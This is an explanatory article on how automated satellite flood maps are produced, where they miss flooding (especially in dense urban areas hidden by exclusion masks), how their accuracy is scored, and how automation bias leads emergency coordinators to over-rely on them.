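# Over-reliance on automated hazard maps in emergency response decisions

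## How automated hazard maps are made and used in a disaster

An automated hazard map shows where a flood, fire, landslide or other hazard was, is or will be. Software draws it with little or no human checking of each part. Emergency services use these maps to decide where to look first, whom to move, and where to send boats, crews and supplies. The maps arrive quickly and cover ground that nobody can reach, but parts of them are wrong. Over-reliance means following those parts when the people in charge had good reason, or an easy way, to do otherwise.

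Suppose a coordinator has four boats on the morning after a river burst its banks, and has just received a flood map made from a satellite pass before dawn. The map marks a wide area of water over the farmland to the east, but none in the dense old district west of the river, where several thousand people live. The coordinator must decide whether to send the boats east.

That depends on why the district is blank. It may be dry, it may have flooded after the satellite passed over, or the satellite's instrument may be unable to detect water between buildings, in which case the blank doesn't show whether the district is flooded. The coordinator cannot tell which is true from the flood layer alone, and the reasons lie in how the map was made.

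### Four kinds of map

Four different map products all tend to appear as coloured areas on a street plan, so it matters which one is on the screen.

A long-term hazard zone marks land where floods are likely over years or decades, such as land with a one per cent chance of flooding in any given year. It does not reflect recent rain. Specialists use software to compute these zones from river records and terrain data, but they choose the inputs themselves and have time to check the result. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, offers a related modelled product on demand. The European Environment Agency (2020) describes it as an estimate of the flood based on discharges and water levels, made with statistics or a runoff model, for use in preparedness and recovery.

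Forecast inundation is the area predicted to flood in the coming hours or days. A river model uses a weather forecast to calculate water levels and then the flooded area. Once someone has set up these steps, they can run automatically on a schedule.

Observed flood extent is the area that was under water when a satellite passed over. In the older method of mapping it, an authorised user requests a map, and analysts gather and interpret images, which takes hours or days. In the newer method, software processes every incoming image, whether or not anyone has requested a map. *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Copernicus service that does this for the whole world, with no human intervention beyond system maintenance.

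A building damage map shows which buildings a hazard has damaged. In a flood, these aren't always the buildings standing in water, because a house can survive a metre of water intact and a collapsed one can be dry by the time anyone looks. Damage mapping is less automated than flood mapping. Lee and Li (2026) report in *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* that analysts still rely on optical images to assess damage to buildings and roads because people find them easy to read. The task is starting to appear in tests of AI agents. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) includes a query about the 2022 Pakistan floods in which the agent must separate flooded places from destroyed ones and overlay poverty data to prioritise reconstruction grants.

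The coordinator's map is an observed flood extent map of the fully automatic kind, and the rest of this account follows it.

### From the satellite pass to the control room

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works through cloud and in the dark. The radar sends out microwave pulses and records the strength of the echo from each patch of ground. The image goes to a Copernicus data hub, which the mapping service checks every ten minutes. Downloading the image takes less than ten minutes, and correcting it takes up to 35 minutes. Three flood-detection algorithms then run for about 45 minutes on average, and the finished map reaches users within another ten minutes. Wagner and colleagues put the total time from sensing to delivery at under five hours on a normal day and under 90 minutes at best.

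Five hours is fast for satellite mapping, but a river can rise into another street in that time. With two satellites in orbit, the average gap between images is one to three days over Europe, four to six over other priority regions and six to twelve over most other land. A flood that peaks between images may therefore never be mapped at its full extent.

**Why water is dark.** Rough ground scatters a radar pulse in all directions, including back towards the satellite. Calm water reflects the pulse like a mirror, and because the pulse arrives at a slant, it bounces away from the satellite. The sensor receives almost nothing, so the water appears dark.

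Whether a surface counts as smooth depends on the radar's wavelength, which is 5.5 centimetres for Sentinel-1. A runway or motorway is smooth at that scale, so it reflects the signal away from the satellite and appears dark, as smooth water does. The Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *GFM Product Output Layers*, the technical description of the global service, lists dry sand, frozen ground and wet snow as further look-alikes. Ground in the radar shadow of a hill or forest edge also appears dark because it returns no signal. Wind and heavy rain can make a flooded field look like land because they roughen the water, which strengthens the echo.

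Flooding is even harder to detect in streets. When a radar pulse hits a wall standing in floodwater, it can bounce between the wall and the water and go straight back to the satellite. This effect, called double bounce, makes a flooded street look bright, so software that looks for dark pixels labels it dry. *ALTIS* (2026), which presents a system for scoring flood damage property by property, describes this as a fundamental failure of the older detection methods in cities. Often the brightness barely changes when a street floods, because buildings that meet the ground at right angles already give a very strong echo on a dry day. Large pixels make detection harder still. *Urban Flood Observations* (2026), a hand-labelled set of images of flooded towns, was built at 3-metre resolution partly because 10-metre data can be too coarse for built-up areas. The global service works at 20 metres,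 so one pixel can cover a street and the roofs on both sides.

Radar can also record the phase of the returning wave, meaning the point in its cycle at which it arrives. If nothing in a pixel has moved between two passes, the phase patterns of the two images match, which is called high coherence. Towns normally have high coherence because buildings don't move. When water surrounds the buildings, the pattern changes and coherence falls, even where brightness hardly does. Lee and Li note a weakness of this method, which is that moving vehicles, crowds and new construction also lower coherence. Collapsed buildings lower it too, so the damage query in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* also uses the difference in how surfaces reflect radar, since smooth water reflects the pulse away while rubble scatters it.

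*Towards Digital Twin in Flood Forecasting with Data Assimilation Satellite Earth Observations* (2025) explains that the image files that feed the global service keep the strength of the radar echo and discard its phase, so the coordinator's map contains no phase information. The study needed a second, coherence-based method to get a better map of floodwater in town in the Alzette river catchment.

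**Optical images** are ordinary pictures plus some infrared bands. Water absorbs near-infrared and shortwave-infrared light, so flooded land looks dark in those bands, and their longer wavelengths get through thin cloud better than visible light does. Thick cloud blocks them, though, and it tends to accompany floods. Satellites sometimes pass over soon after a flood. Landsat-9 captured a Nepalese valley about two hours after a glacier collapse sent a flash flood down it on 26 August 2026. The European Space Agency's *Nepal flash flood imaged by satellites* (2026) used the shortwave-infrared channels to help tell water and ice from cloud, while search-and-rescue teams were still trying to reach places the flood had cut off.

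### How each pixel gets its label

The simplest method is to set a brightness threshold and classify every darker pixel as water. If the image contains plenty of both water and land, a graph of the number of pixels at each brightness has two peaks, and the threshold is set at the dip between them. But a flood usually covers a small part of a satellite scene, and the land pixels then hide the water peak.

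The global service runs three algorithms that deal with this differently. The single-image algorithm, from the German Aerospace Centre, divides the scene into tiles, picks those whose brightness values are likely to form two humps, finds a cut-off in each and applies the average cut-off to the whole scene. It then refines the result using elevation, slope and the size of each patch of water. The dual-image algorithm, from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, looks for pixels that have darkened since the previous scene from the same orbit. This helps it avoid mapping runways as floodwater, since they were dark in the previous scene too, but it can still miss flooded streets that never went dark.

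The time-series algorithm, from the Vienna University of Technology, has a model of how bright each pixel ought to be on each day of the year. It weighs the observed brightness *b* under two hypotheses, using Bayes' theorem:

P(flood | b) = p(b | water) P(flood) / [ p(b | water) P(flood) + p(b | land) P(land) ]

As an example with invented numbers, if water is four times as likely as that field in that season to return an echo this weak, and the probability of flood was 50 per cent beforehand, the echo raises it to 80 per cent.

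The service marks a pixel as flooded when at least two of the three algorithms classify it as flooded. If one algorithm fails to run and the other two disagree, the service uses the more confident result, or marks the pixel as flooded if they are equally confident. The service also averages the three algorithms' scores into a likelihood layer that runs from 0 to 100. This is an uncertainty layer, an extra map layer that shows how confident the system is at each place.

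A neural network learns its rule from examples. For example, in *ExEBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models on extreme events, each training tile is 512 pixels square and has eight layers, including radar brightness before and after the flood and coherence before and during it. A matching mask labels every pixel as not flooded, flooded open land, or flooded urban land. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles the masks. Because the network uses a pixel's surroundings as well as its brightness, it can learn that runways, unlike floods, are straight. It can also learn patterns that occur only by chance in the training set, and nobody can tell from the weights which it has learned.

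Maps made with large AI models still depend on a cut-off. In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran a 600-million-parameter model from NASA and IBM on optical images. They masked out cloud, cut the images into tiles, used the model to score every pixel, and classed pixels scoring above 0.5 as flooded. Further filters removed terrain shadow, haze and misclassified vegetation. The method detected almost no flooding in built-up areas. Lowering the cut-off would detect more real floodwater but also produce more false detections. Someone has to choose this number, which rarely appears on the map.

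### Removing the river, and masking the town

The water detected so far includes rivers and lakes, so the service excludes water that is normally there. It uses a reference map for each month, made from radar images from 2017 to 2021, that shows both permanent and seasonal water. If the algorithms find water where the reference map already shows it, the service removes the pixel's flood label.

That step depends on a judgement about what counts as a flood. In a monsoon region, land that is under water every August is treated as "normal" water in August, even if people live there. Other products include all surface water, and Kolluru and colleagues found that some of their model's apparent error came from comparing it with references that defined water differently. If the reference map of normal water is outdated, its errors also carry over into the flood map.

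The service then applies an exclusion mask, which determines how the coordinator's western district looks on the map. The mask covers places where this radar cannot show whether land is flooded: towns, forests, permanently dark surfaces such as sand and tarmac, radar shadow, and ground more than 15 metres above the nearest watercourse. Wagner and colleagues report that it covers 69.9 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Much of that is high ground where no one expects a flood. But 32 per cent of land is masked because the radar is insensitive there, mainly in dense forest and built-up areas, and they state that the service cannot map flooding in dense urban settings.

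The Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Product User Manual* (2025) is inconsistent about how the flood layer treats masked areas, where the system is insensitive to flooding. One passage tells users to treat excluded pixels as having no data. Another says the software changes flood pixels under the mask to 0, the code for "No flood". A third says that pixels already classed as flooded stay visible. On any of these readings, a flooded street that the algorithms missed has the same 0 in the flood layer as a dry field. The separate mask layer shows that the district is unobserved, but a coordinator who looks only at the flood layer will see a town with no flood.

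The same gap weakens the service's estimate of how many people a flood affects. The service lays the flood map over a population grid and counts nobody on streets coded 0, so the estimate is least reliable in the most densely populated areas.

### What the map is for

The decisions that draw on such maps need different things from them, and the damage from an error differs too.

Errors in an automatic map do the least harm when the map is used for reconnaissance, where sending a drone or a helicopter to the wrong valley wastes an hour. Automatic maps also give other mapmakers a first look at the area. One stated purpose of the global service is to help users pick the right area when they order a detailed map from analysts.

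Evacuation has to happen before the water arrives, so it depends mainly on forecasts and long-term flood zones. A map of observed flooding helps with the next town downstream or with people already surrounded by water. When responders plan routes, missing a flooded road is worse than a false alarm, because it can send an ambulance into the water rather than on a detour. Floods on roads are difficult for radar to detect because roads are narrow, smooth and often lined with buildings.

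The coordinator is responsible for sending out rescue teams. *ExEBench* gives prioritising rescue as one reason detecting floods in cities matters. Aid comes later and is based on counts of people and buildings, so any omissions in the population overlay carry over into those decisions. The manual expects civil-protection agencies to take the maps as an automatic feed and non-experts to receive a ready-to-print version. Both arrangements make the person deciding slightly less likely to see the layers that explain why an area on the map is blank.

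### Counting the errors

A missed flood, or omission error, is a flooded place that the map shows as dry. A false alarm, or commission error, is a dry place that the map shows as flooded. An unobserved area is a place for which the map has no usable information, which is different from a place observed to be dry.

Take an invented valley of 120 equal squares, of which the satellite could observe 100.

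| | Truly flooded | Truly dry |
|---|---|---|
| Map marks flooded | 12 | 4 (false alarms) |
| Map marks dry | 8 (missed floods) | 76 |
| Unobserved | 10 | 10 |

Setting aside the bottom row, recall is the share of flooded places that the map marks as flooded, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of places marked as flooded that really are, here 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both the map and the reference mark as flooded, divided by the area that either marks, here 12 out of 24, or 50 per cent. Some of the flood literature calls this the critical success index.

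Plain accuracy, the share of squares the map gets right, is 88 per cent here, but a map with no flood marked anywhere would score 80 per cent. Most land is dry most of the time, so accuracy makes every flood map look better than it is.

If we put the bottom row back and the software codes unobserved squares as dry, precision stays the same, but recall drops to 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent, and IoU to 12 out of 34, about 35 per cent, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Anyone quoting a score for a flood map therefore needs to say how unobserved squares were treated and where the reference map came from. When Wagner and colleagues evaluated the global service, trained interpreters produced the reference mainly from the same radar images. This fairly tests how well the algorithms extract what is visible in the images. But water that leaves no trace in them can be missing from both the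 map and the reference, and the omission then doesn't lower the score.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following an automated hazard map in a place where it is wrong and where available evidence or a practical check would have justified a different decision.

Suppose the coordinator sends all four boats east, and the western district turns out to be under a metre and a half of water. Whether this was over-reliance on the map depends on what else the coordinator could have checked in time. If the phones were down, no drone could fly, and the map came as a printout without its mask, the decision was reasonable despite the bad outcome. It was over-reliance if forty emergency calls from the district were waiting in the queue, or if the coordinator had time to open the mask with one click.

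Responders can act on an imperfect map without over-relying on it. In the valley above, a crew sent to a square marked as flooded finds water three times out of four, compared with one time in five for a crew sent to an observed square chosen at random. A coordinator who refused to use the map because it misses 40 per cent of the observed flood would do far worse than one who used it. Waiting for a perfect map also leads to casualties.

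Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an automated output when it is correct. Earlier errors can lead to it. The Copernicus Emergency Management Service warns that false alarms could cause frustration and mistrust. For example, a coordinator who responded to two false flood detections at an airfield last spring may not send boats when a third detection is correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It is a habit, whereas over-reliance happens in a particular case. Someone with the habit may go years without consequences because the map is right most of the time, which reinforces not checking. A person without the habit can also follow a wrong map, after looking hard at thin evidence and misjudging it. To tell whether habit or misjudgment was responsible, an investigator needs to know what other evidence the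 coordinator had at the time and whether anyone looked at it.

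## What theory predicts when responders lean on an imperfect map

### How likely is a blank area to be flooded?

Whether the coordinator can safely leave the western district without a boat depends on how likely a place is to be flooded when the map shows it as dry. Three numbers determine that probability. The first is the prior chance of flooding, p, which the coordinator would estimate from the rainfall, river gauges and terrain before seeing the map. The second is the map's recall, r. The third is the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of dry places that the map wrongly marks as flooded. f is easy to confuse with the share of marks that are wrong. In the invented valley above, the map wrongly marked 4 of the 80 dry squares, so f was 5 per cent, but it made only 16 marks in total, so 25 per cent of its marks were wrong.

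Of all the places on the map, a share p(1 − r) is flooded and missed, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is dry and correctly left blank. Together these make up the whole blank area, so the chance that a blank place is flooded is:

P(flooded | mapped dry) = p(1 − r) / [ p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

Suppose a place has a 30 per cent chance of flooding before anyone checks the map. On the farmland, the map might have a recall of 91 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. If the map is blank there, the formula puts the chance of flooding at 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.679), or about 4 per cent, so the blank is good evidence that the place is dry. In the dense district, recall might be 32 per cent and the false-alarm rate 6 per cent. The chance of flooding is then 0.204 / (0.204 + 0.658), or about 24 per cent. That is close to the original 30 per cent, so a blank gives the coordinator almost no information.

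Those rates are illustrative, but the ones for the town are plausible. *Urban Flood Observations* compared a NASA model that uses Sentinel-1 radar with hand-drawn labels of flooded towns. The model had an average recall of 46.2 per cent and false-alarm rate of 4.2 per cent, which would put the answer at about 19 per cent.

A mark in the same district is much more informative than a blank. With the illustrative rates for the town, a mark raises the chance that a place is flooded from 30 to about 70 per cent. A coordinator who learns that the marks are usually right therefore learns very little about whether unmarked places are dry.

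Where a mask removes every detection, r and f are both zero and the formula returns p. The map adds no information there, so the coordinator should keep the earlier estimate based on the gauges and terrain. As with the Copernicus service, *Mapping Global Floods with 10 Years of Satellite Radar Data* (2024) comes with an exclusion mask, which covers towns, arid regions and rough terrain to show users where detection may be unreliable.

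The prior matters as much as the map does. If forty emergency calls from the district raise p to 80 per cent, a blank on the map lowers it only to 74. With the same prior, a blank on the much better farmland map would still leave a 27 per cent chance of flooding. The formula also gives an average over places of one kind, and errors cluster, so a blank district with a 24 per cent figure may be almost entirely dry or largely under water.

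### Ten boats and two districts

These errors directly affect how boats are allocated. Suppose an open district has 500 people in flooded homes and the map shows 90 per cent of them, while a dense district has 1,000 and the map shows 30 per cent. The coordinator divides ten boats between the districts in proportion to need.

| District | People in flooded homes | People the map shows | Boats by mapped need | Boats by true need |
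|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 500 | 450 | 6 | 3 |
| Dense | 1,000 | 300 | 4 | 7 |

The mapped split leaves each boat in the dense district with 250 people to fetch, against 83 in the open one.

The harm comes from recall that differs between the two districts, not from low recall alone. If the map showed only 30 per cent of the people in each district, the counts would be 150 and 300, and the boats would go 3 to 7, as they should. For sharing out boats, a map that is equally poor everywhere can be better than one that is excellent on farmland and poor in town, even though the second would score higher overall.

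A coordinator who knows each district's recall can correct the counts by dividing by it, which gives 450 / 0.9 = 500 and 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. Even a rough recall figure helps. If recall in the dense district is known only to lie between 20 and 40 per cent, the corrected count is between 750 and 1,500, and the district gets at least six of the ten boats. The correction doesn't work under a mask, because the count there is zero and stays zero after division. There the coordinator has to start from how many people live in the district and how likely it was to flood.

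### Why crews discover only half of the errors

A service may not discover and correct its map's missed floods, even over a few seasons, because crews go where the map shows water. They report a false alarm when they arrive at a dry field, but nobody goes to the places the map shows as dry, so nobody reports the floods there.

In the valley, crews who visited all 16 marked squares would find water in 12 and log a success rate of 75 per cent. The log would not include the 8 flooded squares that the map missed. Suppose the developers respond to complaints about wasted trips by making the software stricter. The new version drops three of the four false alarms but also loses three real floods. Crews now find water in 9 of the 10 marked squares, so the logged success rate rises to 90 per cent and people trust the map more, even though its recall has fallen from 60 per cent to 45.

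Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors follow up only the patients who test positive. In a flood, some evidence still comes from places the map did not flag, because stranded people telephone, neighbours post photographs, and surveyors visit weeks later. But these reports correct people's estimate of the map's accuracy only if someone compares them with what the map showed at the time.

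### Random checks where the map shows dry ground

The remedy is to check a random sample of the places that the map shows as dry. A check can be a phone call, a drone photograph or a look from a passing crew.

If n random checks of the blank places on a map find no flooding, the 95 per cent upper bound on the flooded share of those places is roughly 3/n. Let s be the flooded share. The chance that all n checks find dry ground is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − s) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so s is about 3/n.

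Ten clean checks give a bound of 30 per cent by the shortcut and 26 per cent by the exact formula, so they can't rule out the 24 per cent that the dense district started with. Thirty clean checks lower the bound to about 10 per cent, and about 75 lower it to 4 per cent. Small samples are much more useful for detecting a bad map than for confirming a good one. If a quarter of the homes in the district are flooded, ten random checks have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

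The bound applies only to the area the checks were drawn from. Suppose a service makes 90 checks across all the land mapped as dry, finds no flooding, and announces that at most 3.3 per cent of it is flooded. If the dense district makes up a tenth of that land, only about nine checks fell there, and more than a quarter of the district could still be under water. Towns and woods need their own samples because missed floods aren't spread evenly. Kolluru and colleagues found that their model missed floods mainly in cloud-masked areas and under dense vegetation, and that agreement in built-up areas was close to zero, with an IoU of 4 per cent.

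The checks also have to be random in practice. Crews tend to look at places they can drive to, and those are more likely to be dry. An unanswered phone call doesn't count as a check, since the house may be empty because it is flooded.

### The psychology of not looking

All of this assumes that a coordinator gives a blank area its proper weight, which research in aviation psychology gives reason to doubt. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights, attribute two kinds of error to automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

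Mapmakers also use "omission" and "commission" for faults in the map itself, which can cause confusion. When a map misses a flood, the coordinator makes a human omission error only by failing to look further when there was reason to.

A blank area on the map can lead to either an omission error or a commission error. A coordinator who never thinks about the western district because nothing on the screen draws attention to it makes an omission error. One who takes the blank to mean "no flood" and therefore sets aside forty calls makes a commission error. A prompt to look would help the first coordinator, but it won't help someone who has looked and decided to believe the map. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka designed several studies to test whether people fail to seek other information or see it and discount it.

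Another study in that report tested whether aids cause omission errors or people would miss the same events anyway. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a route map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. Of the six unannounced events, aided students missed 2.44 on average, and unaided students missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

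They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent. So people can rely too much on a system they underrate, and a coordinator who sincerely says that flood maps are often wrong may still fail to open the mask layer.

**Workload.** Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on this and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, it results from how people divide their attention and need not involve laziness. A coordinator who is answering radios and finding fuel for boats will pay less attention to whatever seems to run by itself. The aid does not necessarily free up attention for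 other tasks, either. Skitka's students who had an aid tracked the target no better than those without one and found the work just as hard.

People under time pressure stop revising their first impression sooner. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, report an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. Rastogi's group proposed giving people more time where the AI's confidence was low. For flood maps, this would mean spending the extra time on places where the likelihood layer shows low confidence. It would not help responders catch the error when the software wrongly labels a street dry with high confidence.

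**Accountability** is the least settled of these influences. Making people answer for the result may not make them check more carefully. When Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable their pilots were, performance didn't change significantly. A difference emerged only in later analysis, among pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord. That is weak evidence, because those pilots may have been more careful anyway. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings, writing mainly about military systems, worries that the software itself may weaken the user's sense of responsibility. If both are right, requiring the coordinator to sign for each decision will achieve little unless the coordinator also feels responsible for it.

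Alberdi (2009) and co-authors argue that many of these effects come from ordinary decision-making under uncertainty rather than from complacency, and that how people use a computer's help depends on the particular case, their skill and the design of the tool. The boat example fits this view. A coordinator who divides the boats 6 to 4 may be attentive and have made a sensible inference from counts that nobody labelled as incomplete. Printing the recall for each district would help that coordinator, but a reminder to be more vigilant would not.

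### From the cockpit to the control room

The biggest difference between the aviation work and emergency response is how much time and effort a check takes. Skitka's students only had to glance at infallible gauges on the same screen. A coordinator has to make a phone call, fly a drone or send a boat, and each of these can fail or mislead. Some behaviour that would be plain bias in the simulator is therefore reasonable in a control room. The comparison holds closely only where a check is quick and easy, as with opening the mask layer.

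The control room also gets calls for help from flooded people, a check that the simulator lacked. These calls should reveal some omission errors that would go unnoticed in a cockpit. This check works badly when the phone network is down, and it may work worst for people who can't call.

Other differences make the problem worse. The students' aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and its failures were spread across the whole session. A flood map can be that accurate on farmland and very inaccurate in the town next to it, and a coordinator who learned to trust it on the farmland has no obvious sign that it is less reliable in town. Coordinators also get poorer feedback. A pilot who misses a warning often finds out within minutes, but because of the checking loop, a coordinator may never find out about a missed flood.

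Decisions in a control room also involve more people than those in a cockpit. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation. Design and organisation probably matter more in a control room than in a cockpit. A technician may remove the mask to make a clean printout, and a manager may allow no time for checks. If the coordinator then follows the map into an error, those earlier choices have contributed to it.

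Omission errors should also occur with hazard maps, since they need only a busy person and an area where nothing on the screen draws attention. Commission errors in response to false marks should matter less, because the crew will find a dry field and report it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates an operator with a neural network, reports that handing control back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. This finding seems to apply to hazard maps too. Random checks would have a similar effect, since they make staff periodically judge for themselves whether a place is flooded.

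### The case for following a poor map anyway

Knowing all this could lead a cautious coordinator to make the worse mistake of holding the boats until somebody confirms the map. Defenders of poor maps have a strong case against waiting, beyond the point that some information is better than none.

If each of the ten boats brings out 20 people an hour, together they bring out 200 an hour as long as both districts still have people to rescue. Six boats take just over four hours to empty the open district. If everyone is in equal danger, the wrong split of 6 to 4 saves exactly as many people in those four hours as the right split of 3 to 7 would. Waiting an hour for a better map leaves 200 people in flooded homes who could have been out, and boats already launched can be moved when better information comes in. The wrong split does lead to more deaths if water is rising faster in the dense district,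 or if the boats can't cross the river once they have launched.

Skitka's figures also support the defenders. Across all 100 events, the aided students gave 88.67 correct responses on average and the unaided students 83.68. The averages imply that the aided students gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The unaided students had perfect gauges to consult. A coordinator with no map may have nothing comparable, so the gain from even a poor map could be larger.

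That score counts every event equally, though. If each error on the twelve events that the aid got wrong had done about twice as much harm as an error elsewhere, the aided group would have done worse overall. Missed floods in a crowded district could easily be that much worse than wasted trips to a field.

Waiting for a check is worth it if c × G is greater than L, where c is the chance that the check reveals flooding the map missed, G is the number of lives saved by then changing the plan, and L is the number lost through the delay. For the blank area over farmland, which has a 4 per cent chance of flooding, G would have to be about 25 times L, so the coordinator should almost always start the rescue without waiting. In the dense district, where the chance is 24 per cent, G would only have to be a little over 4 times L, which is quite possible when a thousand people live there.

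The weakest part of the case for following the map is the assumption that the coordinator has no other information. The coordinator nearly always knows something else, such as where the low ground is and how many people live on it. The case also supports sending boats to the marked water, where the map is informative, but not treating the blank district as dry, because there the map was hardly better than no map.

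Responders can also check the map without delaying the boats. If the boats leave for the marked water at once while someone in the control room calls households in the western district, L is close to zero, and almost any chance of finding a missed flood justifies the calls.

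## Accuracy tests: where mapped flood extent is wrong

The value of a blank area on the map depends on the map's recall, which can only be measured by comparison with floods mapped by other means. Kolluru and colleagues did this for Prithvi-EO-2.0, the NASA and IBM model for optical images. They ran the distributed model without further training on 19 floods between 2017 and 2025, none of which overlapped in place or time with the 11 floods it was trained on. The 19 floods cover six continents and include Hurricane Harvey in Texas, the 2023 dam collapse in Libya, and the 2024 floods in Porto Alegre and Valencia.

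The model reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.83 on its benchmark, Sen1Floods11, a set of 446 hand-labelled image tiles. On the 19 new floods, its mean IoU was 0.46, ranging from 0.79 in Libya to 0.13 in Myanmar. If a map and its reference mark flooded areas of equal size, an IoU of 0.83 means that 91 per cent of each area overlaps the other, and an IoU of 0.46 means that 63 per cent does.

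Difficulty with unfamiliar floods probably explains only part of the model's drop in accuracy. In *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) used the same 446 tiles to test a much smaller Prithvi model and a U-Net, an older and widely used type of image network. When the training set included other tiles from the same floods, the two models scored 0.833 and 0.856. When the researchers left a whole flood out of training and tested on it, the averages were 0.768 and 0.777. Testing on an unfamiliar flood therefore lowered both models' scores by less than 0.08, whereas the larger Prithvi model lost 0.37 on the 19 new floods.

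The comparison is imperfect because the hand labels cover all visible water, including rivers and lakes, which is easier to map than new flooding, and the scores exclude pixels that nobody could label. But the difference is large enough to suggest that other things also lowered the score, such as the reference maps, the software around the model, and the kind of land that flooded.

### Two reference maps that disagree

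Kolluru and colleagues had no ground surveys to compare with, so they used two other satellite products. The Copernicus global service covered all 19 floods, and OPERA, a NASA product that maps surface water from optical images, covered 12.

The model's precision averaged 0.49 and its recall 0.90 against the Copernicus maps, so it appeared to mark far too much land as flooded. Its precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.60 against OPERA, so there it appeared to mark too little. The study attributes this difference largely to definitions, because OPERA shows all water while the Copernicus service leaves out water that is normally there.

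Permanent water explains the low recall against OPERA well enough, because the researchers had removed it from the model's map, which was then bound to be counted as missing rivers. It does less to explain the low precision against Copernicus. The filter that removed permanent water used the Copernicus service's own mask, so rivers and lakes should not have remained to count as false alarms. All four of the study's clean-up filters together removed only 277 of the 10,579 square kilometres that the model had marked. Most of the disputed area must have been something else: seasonal water, places that the Copernicus service masks, water that came or went between two satellite passes, or mistakes by the model.

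The scores for single floods show how far apart the references are.

| Flood | Precision against Copernicus | Precision against OPERA | Recall against Copernicus | Recall against OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiduguri, Nigeria | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Valencia, Spain | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Porto Alegre, Brazil | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Cyrenaica, Libya | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

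Of every 100 pixels the model marked as flooded in Maiduguri, OPERA showed water at 98 and the Copernicus map showed flood at 23. So at least 75 were water in both optical products but not flood in the Copernicus radar map. The study suggests that the model was picking up waterlogged farmland. OPERA's agreement with the model doesn't rule this out, because both use the same images and could misclassify a wet field in the same way. The radar map may instead have missed much of the flood, and these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

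The difference in definitions doesn't explain the Libya result. A map of all water should show at least as much as a map of floodwater alone, yet OPERA mapped less water there than the Copernicus service mapped as flood.

The disagreement also affects the study's main claim of success. Kolluru and colleagues call a map operationally useful if its F1 score is above 0.7, and report that 10 of the 19 floods passed. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and a score of 0.7 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.54. The total of ten counts a flood if it passed against either reference. Only seven passed against Copernicus, where the median F1 was 0.60, and the other three, in Nigeria, Spain and Brazil, passed against OPERA alone. The study counts Valencia as a pass because it scored 0.80 against OPERA, but also cites its 0.50 against Copernicus as evidence that the model performs poorly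 in towns. Seven is the better figure to quote because it comes from comparing all 19 floods with the same reference.

The advice to practitioners is too generous for the same reason. The study says the model can be deployed with confidence for river floods and dam failures over open land outside the humid tropics, where it "consistently achieves F1 above 0.7". Against Copernicus, three of the six river floods and one of the three dam failures reached that score. The floods in California, Poland and Uzbekistan did not reach it against either reference.

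### Faults outside the model

A map can also be wrong because of the software that feeds the model and handles its output. Kolluru and colleagues recorded 23 kinds of failure while getting their system working. Eight came from fetching and preparing the images, and these caused 42 per cent of all interruptions. Six came from running the model and five from the filters applied afterwards. The other four came from lining up the map with the reference, and these caused 12 per cent of interruptions but took the most work to fix.

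Many of these faults are routine data errors. For example, two files use different coordinate systems, so the map no longer lines up with the ground. Files from different satellites use different codes for missing data, and the gaps then produce false patterns. Some faults stopped the software, but others made the map worse without any warning, so a faulty map could reach a control room.

The first run on the Brazilian flood had a precision of 4.9 per cent and a recall of 4.6 per cent against OPERA. After the repairs, precision was 82 per cent and recall 72 per cent. The researchers conclude that most of the early error came from the pipeline rather than the model's capacity.

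The "pipeline" problems include both errors in the maps, which matter to responders, and flaws in how the maps were scored. The low first scores reflected misaligned maps, images from different dates and different definitions of water. A misaligned map can send a boat to the wrong street, whereas a different definition of water lowers the score without making the map any less useful. The study doesn't report how much of the improvement came from fixing each problem. The corrected map of Brazil still had a precision of only 36 per cent against Copernicus.

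The repairs may also make the final scores look better than a new user should expect. After each fix, the researchers reran the floods they had already evaluated to check that nothing else had broken. So although the 19 floods were new to the model, the software around it had already been tested on them. An emergency service that sets up its own copy may at first get scores closer to those of the first Brazilian run.

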